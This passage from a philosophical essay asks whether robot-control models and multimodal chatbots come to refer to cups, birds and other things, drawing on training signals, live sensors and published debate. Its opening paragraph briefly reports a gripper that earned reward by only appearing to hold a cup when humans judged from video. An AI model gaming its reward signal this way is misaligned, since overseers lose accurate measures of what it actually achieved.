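where R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and b is the average result so far. If a gripper has picked up a red cup in 6 of 10 attempts, b is 0.6. A success makes the movements more probable with a strength of 0.4, and a failure makes them less probable with a strength of 0.6. Suppose the gripper missed because an internal state placed the cup too far to the left. Training then weakens the connections that led to the mistake, whatever anyone believes about the cup's position. This requires a reliable measure of success, such as a pressure sensor in the gripper. If people judge success from video, a hand that only appears to hold the cup can earn the reward, as in OpenAI's 2017 experiment.

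In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that newer robots are more than language models with bodies attached. They discuss Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence, whose training data combines images, language, readings from the robot's body and sequences of actions. They think training keeps some of these models' states because they help the robot produce particular results. The case for this is strongest where a robot's own failures affect its training, and weaker where the model only imitates people.

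Even then, the benefit is limited to words for things the robot deals with. If it has to fetch the red cup and leave the blue one, training can select states that track redness and cups. If it never deals with birds, this practice doesn't help with the word "bird". As with the frog and the pellet, it is also uncertain whether the state behind "cup" represents cups, because a gripper could succeed by tracking any rigid object with a rim.

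It can also be unclear which part of a robot system refers to things in the world. If failed grasps change only the model that produces movements, they don't help connect the planner's word "cup" to cups. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories.

Two readers of the blog post objected to the whole approach. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that the models understand anything, but one of the readers, Wolfgang Stegemann, argued that a thermometer's reading correlates with temperature without the thermometer understanding it, and that a more complex causal connection wouldn't change this.

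Wojciech Kryszak raised a harder objection about PID controllers, simple devices that can keep an oven at a steady temperature. A controller's internal states, as well as a robot's, are selected because they guide successful behaviour, so it is unclear why only the robot's states should refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller represents temperature, but reference would then be common and fairly unimpressive. They could instead require the system to learn the state for itself, but people decide what counts as success for the robot too. Kryszak also asks how electrical and chemical states in human brains acquire meaning, and anyone who rejects causal explanations needs another answer to that question.

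### Live cameras and sensors

A model can also receive new input from the world after training. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists a streaming version of the planner, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists audio models for live use. If the birdwatcher connects her feeder camera to such a system, its internal states depend on the cardinal while the bird is in view, and its answer to "Is there a cardinal at the feeder?" can change when the bird leaves. The model therefore has what Cojocariu calls causal coupling, even if developers fixed its weights before this cardinal existed.

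A model can have a live connection to the world without a camera. Google's planner can call user-defined functions, and one of these could read a colour meter or a scale under the feeder. The model would receive the reading as text that no person wrote.

The birdwatcher might also type "Let's call this one Pip" while the cardinal is on screen. The model's later uses of "Pip" would then be causally connected to that bird through the camera as well as through her words. But if reference requires an intention to use the name for the bird, the camera doesn't provide that intention.

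A correction made during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends, unless the system stores it or developers use it in later training. If the birdwatcher types "No, that's a house finch", the model may label the next finch correctly without any change to its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that examples in a prompt can give a model's states a temporary function of this kind, and they cite research suggesting that such learning works much like a small amount of training.

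### Comparison with the child at the window

The table compares these systems on four features of the way the child learned about birds at the window.

| System | State depends on the thing now | Can act to get evidence | The thing can correct mistakes | Categories before words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP in training | no | no | no, captions do | no |
| S-model in training | no | no, but records others' actions | yes, through recordings | possibly, if trained in order of age |
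| Planner using a robot | yes | yes, through the robot | yes, but usually not permanently | depends on the encoder |
| Robot-control model trained by its own attempts | yes | yes | yes | depends on the encoder |
| Chatbot with a live camera | yes | by asking the user to move the camera | yes, but usually not permanently | depends on the encoder |

The robot that learns from its own attempts comes closest to the child, but it may learn in a different order. The encoder in the photograph experiment learned to distinguish pictures before it was paired with any words, somewhat as infants distinguish ranges of hue. A robot-control model built on a language model has processed the word "cup" many times before its gripper touches a cup. Cojocariu thinks that later training can't make up for missing the early stages of experience. If a robot learned the word from text, then learned through failed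 grasps to tell cups from pictures of cups, his view would imply that its word "cup" still didn't refer to cups. He would have to explain why the order matters so much when the robot can now find the cup, pick it up and detect its mistakes.
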